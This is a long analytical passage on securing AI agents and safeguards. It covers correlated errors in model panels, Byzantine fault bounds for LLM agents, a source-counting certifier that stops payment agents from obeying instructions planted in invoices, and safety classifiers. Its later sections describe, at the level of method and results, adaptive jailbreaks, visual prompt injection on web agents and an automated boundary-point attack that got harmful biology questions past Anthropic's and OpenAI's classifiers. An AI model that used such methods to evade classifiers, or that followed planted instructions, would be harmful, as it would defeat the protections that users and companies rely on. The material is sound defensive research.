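Researchers have measured how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to when it judges other models' output or labels data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent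 to about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

A more varied panel helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of related models and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But at a correlation of 0.34, even an unlimited number of families would be equivalent to only about three independent voters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

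The effective number compares variances and does not directly give the chance that a vote is wrong. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated that chance for an unlimited number of equally accurate models. They assume that each model errs when a hidden score falls below some cut-off, and that the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model has an error rate of ε, the group's error rate cannot fall below

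Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With an error rate of 10 per cent and ρ of 0.5, this floor is about 3.5 per cent. An unlimited number of such models would therefore do worse than three independent ones, which err 2.8 per cent of the time. The example is not a pessimistic one, because a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden scores produces a correlation of only about 0.25 between the errors themselves.

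Turkmen and colleagues recommend choosing each model for what it adds to the group as well as its accuracy. In one example, a group of models from several developers, averaging 72 per cent accuracy, answered a medical question correctly, while a group made up mostly of GPT models, averaging 81 per cent, got it wrong. Across three data sets, their selection method also did better than choosing the most accurate models.

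Asking one model many times adds even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4 per cent of the time. Voting captured almost none of this improvement because it selects the answer the model gives most often, so the 30 votes largely reflect one model's opinion. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which probably lowered their scores.

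### What unanimous agreement is worth

The company could require unanimity instead of a majority and send every disputed invoice to a person, which would improve safety but reduce liveness. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. Even if they all chose the same wrong option on those five, a unanimous answer would have been right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the majority vote. But the models would have agreed on at most 100 of the 305 questions, so a person would have had to answer at least two-thirds of them.

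Even a unanimous vote can be weak evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they usually gave the same wrong answer on those 51, about 15 per cent of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Choosing an input that fools several models

These correlations describe ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose an unusual one. Suppose a thief writes many versions of a false invoice and can test each on copies of the company's models. If 5.1 per cent of the versions fool every model, matching the share of items that all nine judges got wrong, he needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that works. After 58 attempts, he has about a 95 per cent chance of success. He then sends the company only the version that works, and every model approves it.

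This calculation assumes that the thief can practise on the models the company uses. If the company keeps its choice of models secret, he has to practise on others and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that an input that fools those models also fools the company's.

Earlier research found that jailbreaks transfer very unevenly between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to develop strings of text that often made GPT-3.5 comply with harmful requests but rarely worked on Claude 2. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) that image jailbreaks were hard to transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He found in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) that attacks transfer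 better between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways.

Models also differ greatly in what fools them. In the experiments with invalid approvals described earlier, Nemotron and Llama often tried to act, while GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. A mixed panel can therefore stop some attacks that would fool a single model. But an attacker needs to fool only a majority, so a panel of three that included both Nemotron and Llama could approve a bad action even if the third model rejected it.

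These experiments tested models separately, so they do not measure how often one input would sway a majority of them. They do show why the company cannot estimate its protection against an attacker by putting its measured average correlation into the formula. The correlation may be close to 1 for the input that the attacker finally sends.

### How many dishonest members a group can tolerate

Computer scientists analyse votes differently, starting from the number of members that may fail. A participant with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including lying in concert with others. Suppose every voter receives the same honest input and all non-faulty voters answer correctly. A group with f faulty voters then needs at least 2f + 1 members to guarantee a correct majority, so that the f + 1 correct votes outnumber the f wrong ones.

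Reaching agreement by exchanging messages is harder, because a dishonest member can send different members different messages. Suppose assistant A has to pass a decision to B and C. A tells B to pay, but C reports that A told it to hold the payment. B cannot tell whether A gave two different instructions or C is lying about the one it received. With a fourth assistant, D, the three recipients can compare what each heard from A and follow the majority. If A is honest, one liar among the recipients cannot outvote the rest. If A is the liar, the recipients see the same set of reports and reach the same decision.

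In general, this classical setting requires at least 3f + 1 members. Digital signatures can reduce that number because B and C could show each other A's two conflicting signed messages. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a system that uses signed messages with a known maximum delay and assumes only that most agents in each role are honest. An earlier system required two-thirds of the votes.

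With 15 voters, the first bound allows seven faulty members and the second allows four. But f, the maximum number of faulty members, is an assumption about the attacker that cannot be confirmed mathematically. An invoice that fools eight of the 15 models makes those eight faulty for that decision, even though nobody has broken into them.

A shared service could also make every voter faulty at once. In their test, Manrique and colleagues reached all 15 models through one gateway, OpenRouter. In a payment system, whoever controlled such a gateway could change all 15 votes.

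### Why two experiments with malicious agents disagree

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct group decisions even with six of seven agents malicious, well beyond either bound. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that agents often fail to agree even when all are honest. The attackers' strategy, the task design and whether agents can check an answer could each explain part of the difference.

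#### The attackers' strategy

The "malicious" agents in the first study were weaker models with the same helpful instructions as the others, and they were not trying to deceive anyone. In one version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the mathematics questions in that version, more than half of the malicious agents, on average, had the right answer before discussion began.

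Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen so that the stronger model would usually succeed and the weaker one would often fail. Their method gives more weight to confident agents. One version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, and it produced the perfect results. The other asks agents to state their confidence, and it was right on only 20 to 40 per cent of the safety questions, which tested whether a model would answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

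An attacker could claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this by adding agents that gave unreliable answers and stated 100 per cent confidence in them. In one group of seven, with four copies of GPT-5, two of GPT-4o and one such attacker, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69 to 14 per cent. In another group, four copies of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol answered every competition mathematics problem correctly on their own, but their accuracy fell to 10 per cent after they exchanged answers with three attackers.

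This is strong evidence against trusting stated confidence, even though Lee and colleagues used different questions from the original study. It doesn't directly test the form that reads internal activity, but that form needs access to every model's internals, so it can't safely rely on readings supplied by an agent that an attacker runs.

#### The design of the tasks

Honest agents failed to agree in the second study, and the attackers' strategy cannot explain why. Berdoz and colleagues gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers, none of which was better than another. A run succeeded only if at least two-thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and every honest agent held the same valid number at that point.

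Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without attackers succeeded. The larger of the two Qwen models succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present, when there were none, lowered its success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

The researchers then added one to four agents with instructions to prevent agreement. Success fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on an invalid number. With four attackers among 12 agents, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop, so the voting rule itself let the attackers cause delay. These attackers damaged liveness much more than safety, but Berdoz and colleagues tried only one strategy, aimed at preventing agreement. An attacker who wanted the group to choose a particular number might behave differently.

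The first study did not require this kind of agreement. When six of the seven agents were malicious, the one honest agent had no other honest agent to agree with. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the researchers counted the group as correct on every question, even though an average of only three of the seven agents ended with the right answer.

The two main results therefore measure different things. The second is a reason not to let models negotiate when a simple program would do. Without attackers, a program could settle the numbers game immediately by choosing the lowest proposal. Similarly, a payment system can collect each model's verdict separately and count the verdicts with ordinary software.

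#### Whether agents can check an answer

An agent can work through a mathematics problem and reject a wrong solution, but it cannot check an arbitrary number. This gives groups in the first study an advantage. Being able to check answers is not enough on its own, however. The confidence method also failed on mathematics when the attackers lied, because it relied on confidence even though the agents could have checked the answers.

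Lee and colleagues propose having each agent check the answers it receives. The agent scores them, discards some of those that score lower than its own, and then reconsiders its answer. In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, this kept the honest agents' accuracy at 93 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the confidence method. With seven agents and six rounds, their method requires 91 calls to a model, while a simple vote needs seven. It also depends on each agent being able to recognise a good answer, and the researchers tested only one kind of attacker.

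### Examining the disagreement

Another method is to look at why the models disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and finds where it departs from the others'. Another model then compares the evidence at that point and chooses which reasoning to follow, so a well-supported minority can win. Across four kinds of agent group and four tests, this was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate on average than a majority vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the correct answer in 65 per cent of cases.

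The model that compares the evidence can share the majority's mistake, as Kim and colleagues found with models that grade other models. The method also has no disagreement to examine when every agent makes the same error, which is what a skilled attacker would aim for.

An invoice is harder to check than a mathematics problem. A model can confirm that the total is correct, but it cannot tell from the invoice whether the supplier has really changed banks. If a thief has forged a letter announcing the change, even models with completely independent errors could all accept it as genuine.

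## A payment agent that counts independent sources

A company can guard against a forged letter by comparing it with documents from other sources, as long as one attacker cannot alter them all. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, called a certifier, that does this for an agent that makes payments. The certifier counts how many independent sources support a payment and either lets the agent pay or hands the decision to a person.

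### How the certifier reaches a decision

The agent has to determine the payee, the amount and the account. It finds them in documents such as a purchase order, an invoice and a bank's reply, any of which an attacker may have altered.

Before the agent opens any of these documents, the certifier uses the user's request to fix the transaction number, which sources count, which sources must be present and the largest permitted amount. The documents can fill in the remaining values but cannot change the fixed ones. Without this step, an attacker could leave the evidence for the requested payment alone and steer the agent towards a different payment whose evidence is all genuine.

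A language model then reads each document separately and extracts the values. If it read them together, an instruction planted in the invoice could also change what it reports from the purchase order. Ordinary software puts the values into a standard form, so that "1,200.00" and "1200" match, and applies a different rule to each field.

The agent pays only if the payee, amount and account all pass the certifier's checks. Several sources usually name the payee, so the certifier compares them. The invoiced amount may legitimately differ a little from the order, so the certifier checks only that it does not exceed what the buyer authorised plus a set tolerance. This limits the loss but does not show that the amount is correct. The account usually appears in only one source, so the certifier checks it against records assumed to be tamper-proof.

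### Counting what an attacker must compromise

Pandey and colleagues count control domains rather than documents, because documents are not independent sources if one break-in can change them all. A control domain is everything an attacker would control after a single compromise, such as a supplier's computer system or a government's sanctions office.

For each piece of evidence, the certifier needs the set of domains where compromising any one is enough to remove that evidence. The corruption-distinct count, m, is the fewest domains an attacker must compromise to remove all the evidence. It equals the size of the smallest group of domains that includes at least one member of every set.

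Suppose the company wants to know whether a supplier is under sanctions. The supplier appears on the United Nations list and on the lists of countries A and B, which both copy the UN. The three sets are

{UN}, {A, UN} and {B, UN}.

The UN is in all three sets, so m is 1. An attacker who removes the supplier from the UN list also removes it from the other two. If country C had listed the supplier after its own investigation, its set would be {C} and m would rise to 2.

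Real lists follow the UN in this way. In November 2025, Britain removed sanctions on Syria's president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, after the UN Security Council had done the same, as L'Orient Today's *Britain removes sanctions on Syria's president* (2025) reports. Switzerland also updated its database. It applies changes to the UN lists automatically, according to the Swiss government's *Sanctions* (2025). Guernsey in turn gives effect to the British rules, as the Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Sanctions Notice* (2025) shows. The UN's decision was legitimate, but a false entry in the UN list could presumably spread to other lists in the same way.

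Some of the information needed to spot these links is already public. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), for example, gives the UN as the source of the listing it removes. Somebody still has to turn such records into a map of which sources depend on which others, and Pandey and colleagues suggest reviewing the map every quarter. They put all evidence of unknown origin into one "unknown" domain, so an attacker who hides where a document came from cannot gain extra votes.

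The same counting rule guards against a thief who sends an invoice, a letter and an amended contract, all listing his own account number. If all three come from the supplier's hacked system, they count as one vote. Pandey and colleagues also tried a weaker rule that merged copies but gave each original record a vote. Under that rule, with two sources, a compromised one could get a wrong value accepted by issuing two original records.

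Counting by domain works only if the certifier can verify where each record came from. A thief who can pass off his letter as the bank's counts as two sources, which is a Sybil attack on the evidence. When Pandey and colleagues removed the check on origins in a simulation, this attack succeeded every time.

### How many sources an answer needs

Suppose N independent sources name the payee and an attacker can corrupt at most k of them. The certifier accepts a name if at least N − k sources support it and no other name has that much support.

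With four sources and k = 2, two might name Acme and two Apex. The attacker could have corrupted either pair, and the documents would look the same, so any rule that picks a name will sometimes pick the wrong one. If a fifth source names Acme, Apex could be right only if the attacker had corrupted three sources, which is more than k, so the certifier can safely accept Acme.

In general, the certifier can be sure of giving the right answer during an attack only if

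N > 2k.

This is the same bound as for a correct majority of models, applied to control domains.

Requiring unanimity is safe with fewer sources. N only has to exceed k, because one honest source is enough to prevent unanimous agreement on a false name. But a single corrupted source can stop the payment. The table shows the choice for a company with five independent sources.

| Sources that must agree | Sources an attacker needs to get a false name accepted | Sources an attacker needs to block the right name |
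|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the agent still pays correctly when two sources are corrupt, but it pays the thief if he corrupts a third. A company that is unsure how many sources a thief can corrupt may prefer to require unanimity and accept more interruptions. A company with only two sources has little choice but to require unanimity, because the certifier can't tell which source is right when they disagree.

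Pandey and colleagues prove that their most general rule, which considers all the fields together, stops only when every safe rule would have to stop. Suppose k is 1, so the attacker can corrupt only one source. The invoice and the purchase order disagree about the payee, and the invoice also disagrees with both the purchase order and the contract about the currency. If the invoice were not corrupt, the other two would both have to be. The invoice must therefore be the corrupt source, so the purchase order is right about the payee. The certifier they built would call a person in this case because it decides each field separately. It is equally safe but can stop more often.

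### Facts with a single source

If the invoice is the only source for the account number, reading it carefully cannot protect the agent against an attacker who may have corrupted one source, because the invoice would look the same whether the number was genuine or false. Pandey and colleagues prove that a safe certifier must then either stop or consult a trusted anchor, a record that it assumes the attacker cannot corrupt.

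Their certifier uses two anchors for the account. The bank must confirm that the account belongs to the named payee, and the account must be on a list the company made when it first took on its suppliers. The list matters because a thief can open an account in a matching name. When Pandey and colleagues removed the list in a simulation, such accounts got through every time.

Any letter announcing a change of bank, forged or genuine, would fail the second check, so a person would have to handle every supplier that really changes banks. If that person confirms the change by replying to the letter, a thief who forged it can answer, so the company needs another way to reach the supplier.

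### How often independent evidence exists

Counting independent sources helps only when there are several. Pandey and colleagues first checked this in a collection of sanctions lists in which 70,966 entities had at least one issuing authority. They merged lists from the same country or body, then counted the authorities behind each entity. About three-quarters of the entities had only one authority, and about 25 per cent had at least two, including about 15 per cent with three or more.

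Even these figures are probably too high, because merging lists within a country does not remove copying between countries. *Consolidated Sanctions*, OpenSanctions' description of the collection, says that virtually all sanctions lists are based on the UN's. But the UN's lists contain fewer than 1,500 entities, so copying from them could explain at most about one in seven of the roughly 10,600 entities listed by three or more authorities. Copying between other lists may matter more. The main EU list and the French and Monaco lists each contain between 8,000 and 8,300 entities, which suggests but does not prove that many of their entries have a common origin.

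Pandey and colleagues then examined 450 packages from npm, a registry of JavaScript software, to count the witnesses confirming which source code each package came from. The possible witnesses are the registry entry and a signed build record, which each name a code repository, and a statement in the repository that names the package. About 16 per cent of the packages appeared to have all three. But GitHub's build service had produced every build record, and the repository's statement was stored on GitHub too, so anyone who compromised the repository could forge both. Counting these two as one, none of the 450 packages had three independent witnesses. About 90 per cent of the well-documented ones had exactly two, the registry and the repository. In a sample of 300 Python packages, 32 per cent appeared to have three witnesses, but none had three independent ones.

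Two sources can still expose a false one. In a simulation where a registry pointed to malicious source code, the certifier accepted none of the 450 false claims, while a program that trusted the registry accepted all of them.

In May 2026, attackers took over the publishing process of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and released 84 malicious packages. The packages' build records were valid and named the correct repository, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by SLSA, the project that sets the standard for such records. Unit 42, a security research team, describes a similar attack in June, when one compromised GitHub account led to at least 32 malicious packages with valid records.

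Comparing the registry with the repository would not have revealed the TanStack attack, because the packages came from the project's own process. The attackers used their access to GitHub to publish on npm in TanStack's name, so for projects that publish this way, the registry and the repository may belong to one control domain rather than two.

Companies can sometimes create more independent evidence. SLSA suggests independent rebuilds, like those proposed for compressed models. Such rebuilds would have shown that the TanStack releases differed from a clean build.

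Neither measurement covers invoices. Pandey and colleagues warn that the 15 per cent figure does not mean that 15 per cent of payments have enough evidence for an exact answer. A company would have to examine its own documents to find its own share, and several of those documents may come from the same supplier.

### The test with five models

Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier on simulated payments with five models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model handled 80 payments with five documents apiece. In 54 of the payments, one document contained planted instructions meant to change the payee, the account or the amount. The certifier accepted a value when at least four documents agreed on it. For comparison, an undefended agent read all five documents together and paid whatever the model proposed.

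Opus always ignored the planted instructions. The other four models followed them every time they read an altered document alone. The undefended agent made the fraudulent payment in 72 per cent of attacks with GPT-5.5, 98 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 100 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better when it read the documents together, apparently because the four unaltered documents contradicted the altered one.

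With the certifier, no model made a wrong payment, largely because of the design. One altered document supplies one vote, so a false value could reach four votes only if the model also misread three unaltered documents in the same way. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the model reads unaltered documents reliably. The sample is also small, and zero errors in 54 attacks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 or 6 per cent.

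The certifier stopped at most 4 per cent of the legitimate payments. In a separate test with three documents that all had to agree, it stopped as many as 12 per cent. An attack on one of those documents led it to stop the payment instead of paying correctly.

### How other defences compared

In a further run of 80 payments per model, 44 of them under attack, Pandey and colleagues compared the certifier with their own versions of two other kinds of defence. The first refused any payment whose details came only from untrusted documents, as systems that restrict data flow do. It made no wrong payments and no correct ones. The result is weak evidence of how useful such a system would be in a company that trusts some of its own records, such as purchase orders.

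The second defence checked each payment against a list of approved suppliers, known accounts and a spending limit. It let through up to 18 per cent of payments that were wrong but within its rules, and it refused every legitimate payee that was not yet on its list. With Haiku, it paid correctly in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the certifier. Across the five models, the certifier paid correctly in 96 to 100 per cent of cases and made no wrong payments.

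Pandey and colleagues stress that the certifier paid every new payee without needing a list of approved ones. This seems to conflict with their rule for accounts, which requires the account to be on the company's list. In the experiments with live models, the five documents apparently all gave the account, so the certifier could settle it by a vote. Few companies are likely to have five independent records of a supplier's account number. Those that rely on the list instead would have to add each new supplier before the agent could pay it.

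Another experiment is a better guide to how often the full certifier would stop. It used no language model and let an attacker who knew the rules rewrite one source, add copies and try again after each refusal. Across 2,000 simulated cases, the attacker never got a wrong payment through. But the certifier completed the correct payment in only one of the six types of attack, the one that changed the supplier's name. In the other five, which included false accounts, inflated amounts and a changed currency, it stopped and called a person. Two simpler defences each allowed wrong payments in five of the six types.

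In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) also found an advantage in counting sources. At equal safety, a source-counting rule blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 per cent.

### What the certifier takes for granted

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the certifier against an attacker who adapts to a live model. They used three fixed types of attack on the five models and tested an adaptive attacker only against the decision rules. In both tests, the attacker controlled a single source. They also simulated attackers who coordinated up to three sources, again without a language model, and the certifier gave the right answer whenever N exceeded 2k.

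If the same model extracts the values from every document, a systematic error or a dishonest provider could change all the votes at once, even if the documents are independent. Pandey and colleagues looked for such errors in 150 further payments, using each of the five models alone and then a different model for each document. In 654 readings of honest documents per arrangement, none produced the attacker's value, and no two documents for the same payment produced the same wrong value. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but the experiment did not test a compromised provider.

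The readings revealed a harmless fault. One supplier's name contained Cyrillic letters, which some models converted to Latin ones. Opus did so consistently, and the certifier never had to stop its payments. Haiku converted the name in some documents but not others, so its readings disagreed and the certifier stopped 4 per cent of the payments.

The guarantee also assumes that no one has tampered with the trusted records. In the earlier example of two insiders, a purchasing clerk adds a fictitious supplier and a colleague in finance approves it. If they also open a bank account in the supplier's name and issue a purchase order, the invoice will match the order, the bank will confirm the name and the account will be on the company's list. The certifier would pay, because the insiders control the records it uses to detect fraud.

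## Safety classifiers against attackers who adapt

Counting independent sources protects decisions that depend on facts, such as which account to pay. It does not help when the request itself is dangerous, such as a question to a chatbot about how to make a chemical weapon. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around this training. Some companies therefore add safety classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block what they score as harmful. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI guard leading models this way and that Google DeepMind has pledged to do so.

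### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's system starts from a list of rules in ordinary language, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for chemical weapons in which the rules permit explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful requests and answers. The developers translate and reword these examples, disguise some of them with known jailbreak methods, and have a model invent further attacks. They then fine-tune language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and repeat the process.

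The 2025 system guards the model with two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check on the finished text.

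### The first human tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a best estimate of 4,720. The testers had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's.

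One reported attack seemed to succeed at first because a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the fault.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with many more examples of harmless requests. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The improved method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when it used the broader rules from the human test.

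The testers never attacked these improved versions. The main evidence for their strength is an automated test in which the model refused more than 95 per cent of a fixed set of attacks with classifiers and 14 per cent without them. The human testers therefore spent their thousands of hours on a different system from those with the low rate of false refusals.

### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploit the use of separate classifiers for input and output. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful request through a long, harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in coded language that looks innocent to a classifier that is given only the answer. Like the poisoned wrapper and settings file described earlier, these attacks work because each check examines only part of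 the material.

Such disguises make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one disguise and 49 per cent with another. The gap is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50 per cent more to run than the older pair, so the researchers added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. As the guarded model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

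z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z indicates harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For the roughly 5.5 per cent of traffic in which the probe's score passes a cut-off, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving 55 per cent of the weight to the probe.

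The table compares the four designs. An attack counts as serious if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Attempts by testers | Serious attacks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
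| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less computation, but its gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in the same number of attempts, and they would have found one or none by luck about 12 per cent of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, their rewards and the models they guarded. The result is no evidence of an improvement over the exchange classifier.

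Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the drop did not come from the new design.

Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions in half as much detail as an unguarded model. Participants also found none for the two-stage design without a probe, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The programme's results show what participants could do with the time and rewards they were offered, and a determined attacker may have more of both.

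### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who criticised other researchers for testing defences on fixed sets of old attacks, showed how much difference this makes. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with four families of method:

- gradient methods, which calculate from the model's internals which changes in wording would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success
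- search, in which a language model keeps revising the most promising attempts
- people, who use their own ingenuity.

Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt and tells the model to concentrate on them, let through as little as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent.

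Another defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a different, secret task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. Against one model, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker had no information about MELON, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

Some combinations of defence and model resisted attack better. PIGuard, a detector that screens the text an agent reads, limited the search's success rate to 71 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. But it also blocked so much legitimate work that Gemini completed 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 74 per cent. Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent without reducing the number of tasks completed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind add no robustness. That seems too strong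 for Spotlighting with GPT-5 Mini, though they expect that an attacker with a larger budget would do better against that model.

The human part of the study was a contest in which more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Among people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent, so much of the participants' collective success came from their number and variety.

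### Agents that browse the web

Attackers can also adapt to defences for agents that click through websites. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 imitation web pages with routine-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user has to sign in again. The button leads to the attacker's site, but the address appears only in the page's code. The message looks harmless in a screenshot, and a defence that examines the screenshot cannot detect where the button leads.

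The attacker knew how each defence worked and could use its feedback to revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. On average, attacks succeeded in 91.87 per cent of cases across ten defence configurations for agents that see only the screen, and in 91.99 per cent across 11 configurations for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

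Some defences may have done better than others, but these averages are too high for any of them to have been reliable. If nine of the ten configurations had let every attack through, the tenth would still have let through about 19 per cent. By the same calculation, the best of the 11 let through at least 12 per cent. The researchers counted an agent as compromised if it typed any text into a false sign-in page, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would give away a real password.

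### An automated attack that sees only whether a query gets through

In the human contest, most individual submissions failed. Only 1.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-5 behind MELON at one setting, for example. But an attacker can keep trying, as in the earlier calculation with 300 attempts at a 1 per cent chance each. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success is

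n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. Anthropic's testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 590,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is too many for most groups of people but feasible for a program.

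An attacker's attempts are not independent. An attacker who keeps varying a hopeless idea may never succeed, while one who learns from each failure can succeed much sooner. But learning is hard against a deployed classifier because the attacker sees only whether it blocked a query. When it blocks nearly everything, the attacker can't tell whether the latest change was an improvement.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated search for text that gets harmful questions past a safety classifier. The search measures its progress on inputs close to the classifier's cut-off, where even a small improvement can change the result. It produces a string of apparently random text that causes the classifier to miss a harmful question placed after it. The same string also works for questions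 not used in the search.

In November 2025 the researchers used the automated attack against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In a seven-day contest, about 3,700 hours of human effort had produced only one fully universal jailbreak against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. The table shows the attack's results on questions about biological misuse. The scores measure how many of the expected technical details the answers contained, and they were zero without the attack.

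| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with simple follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

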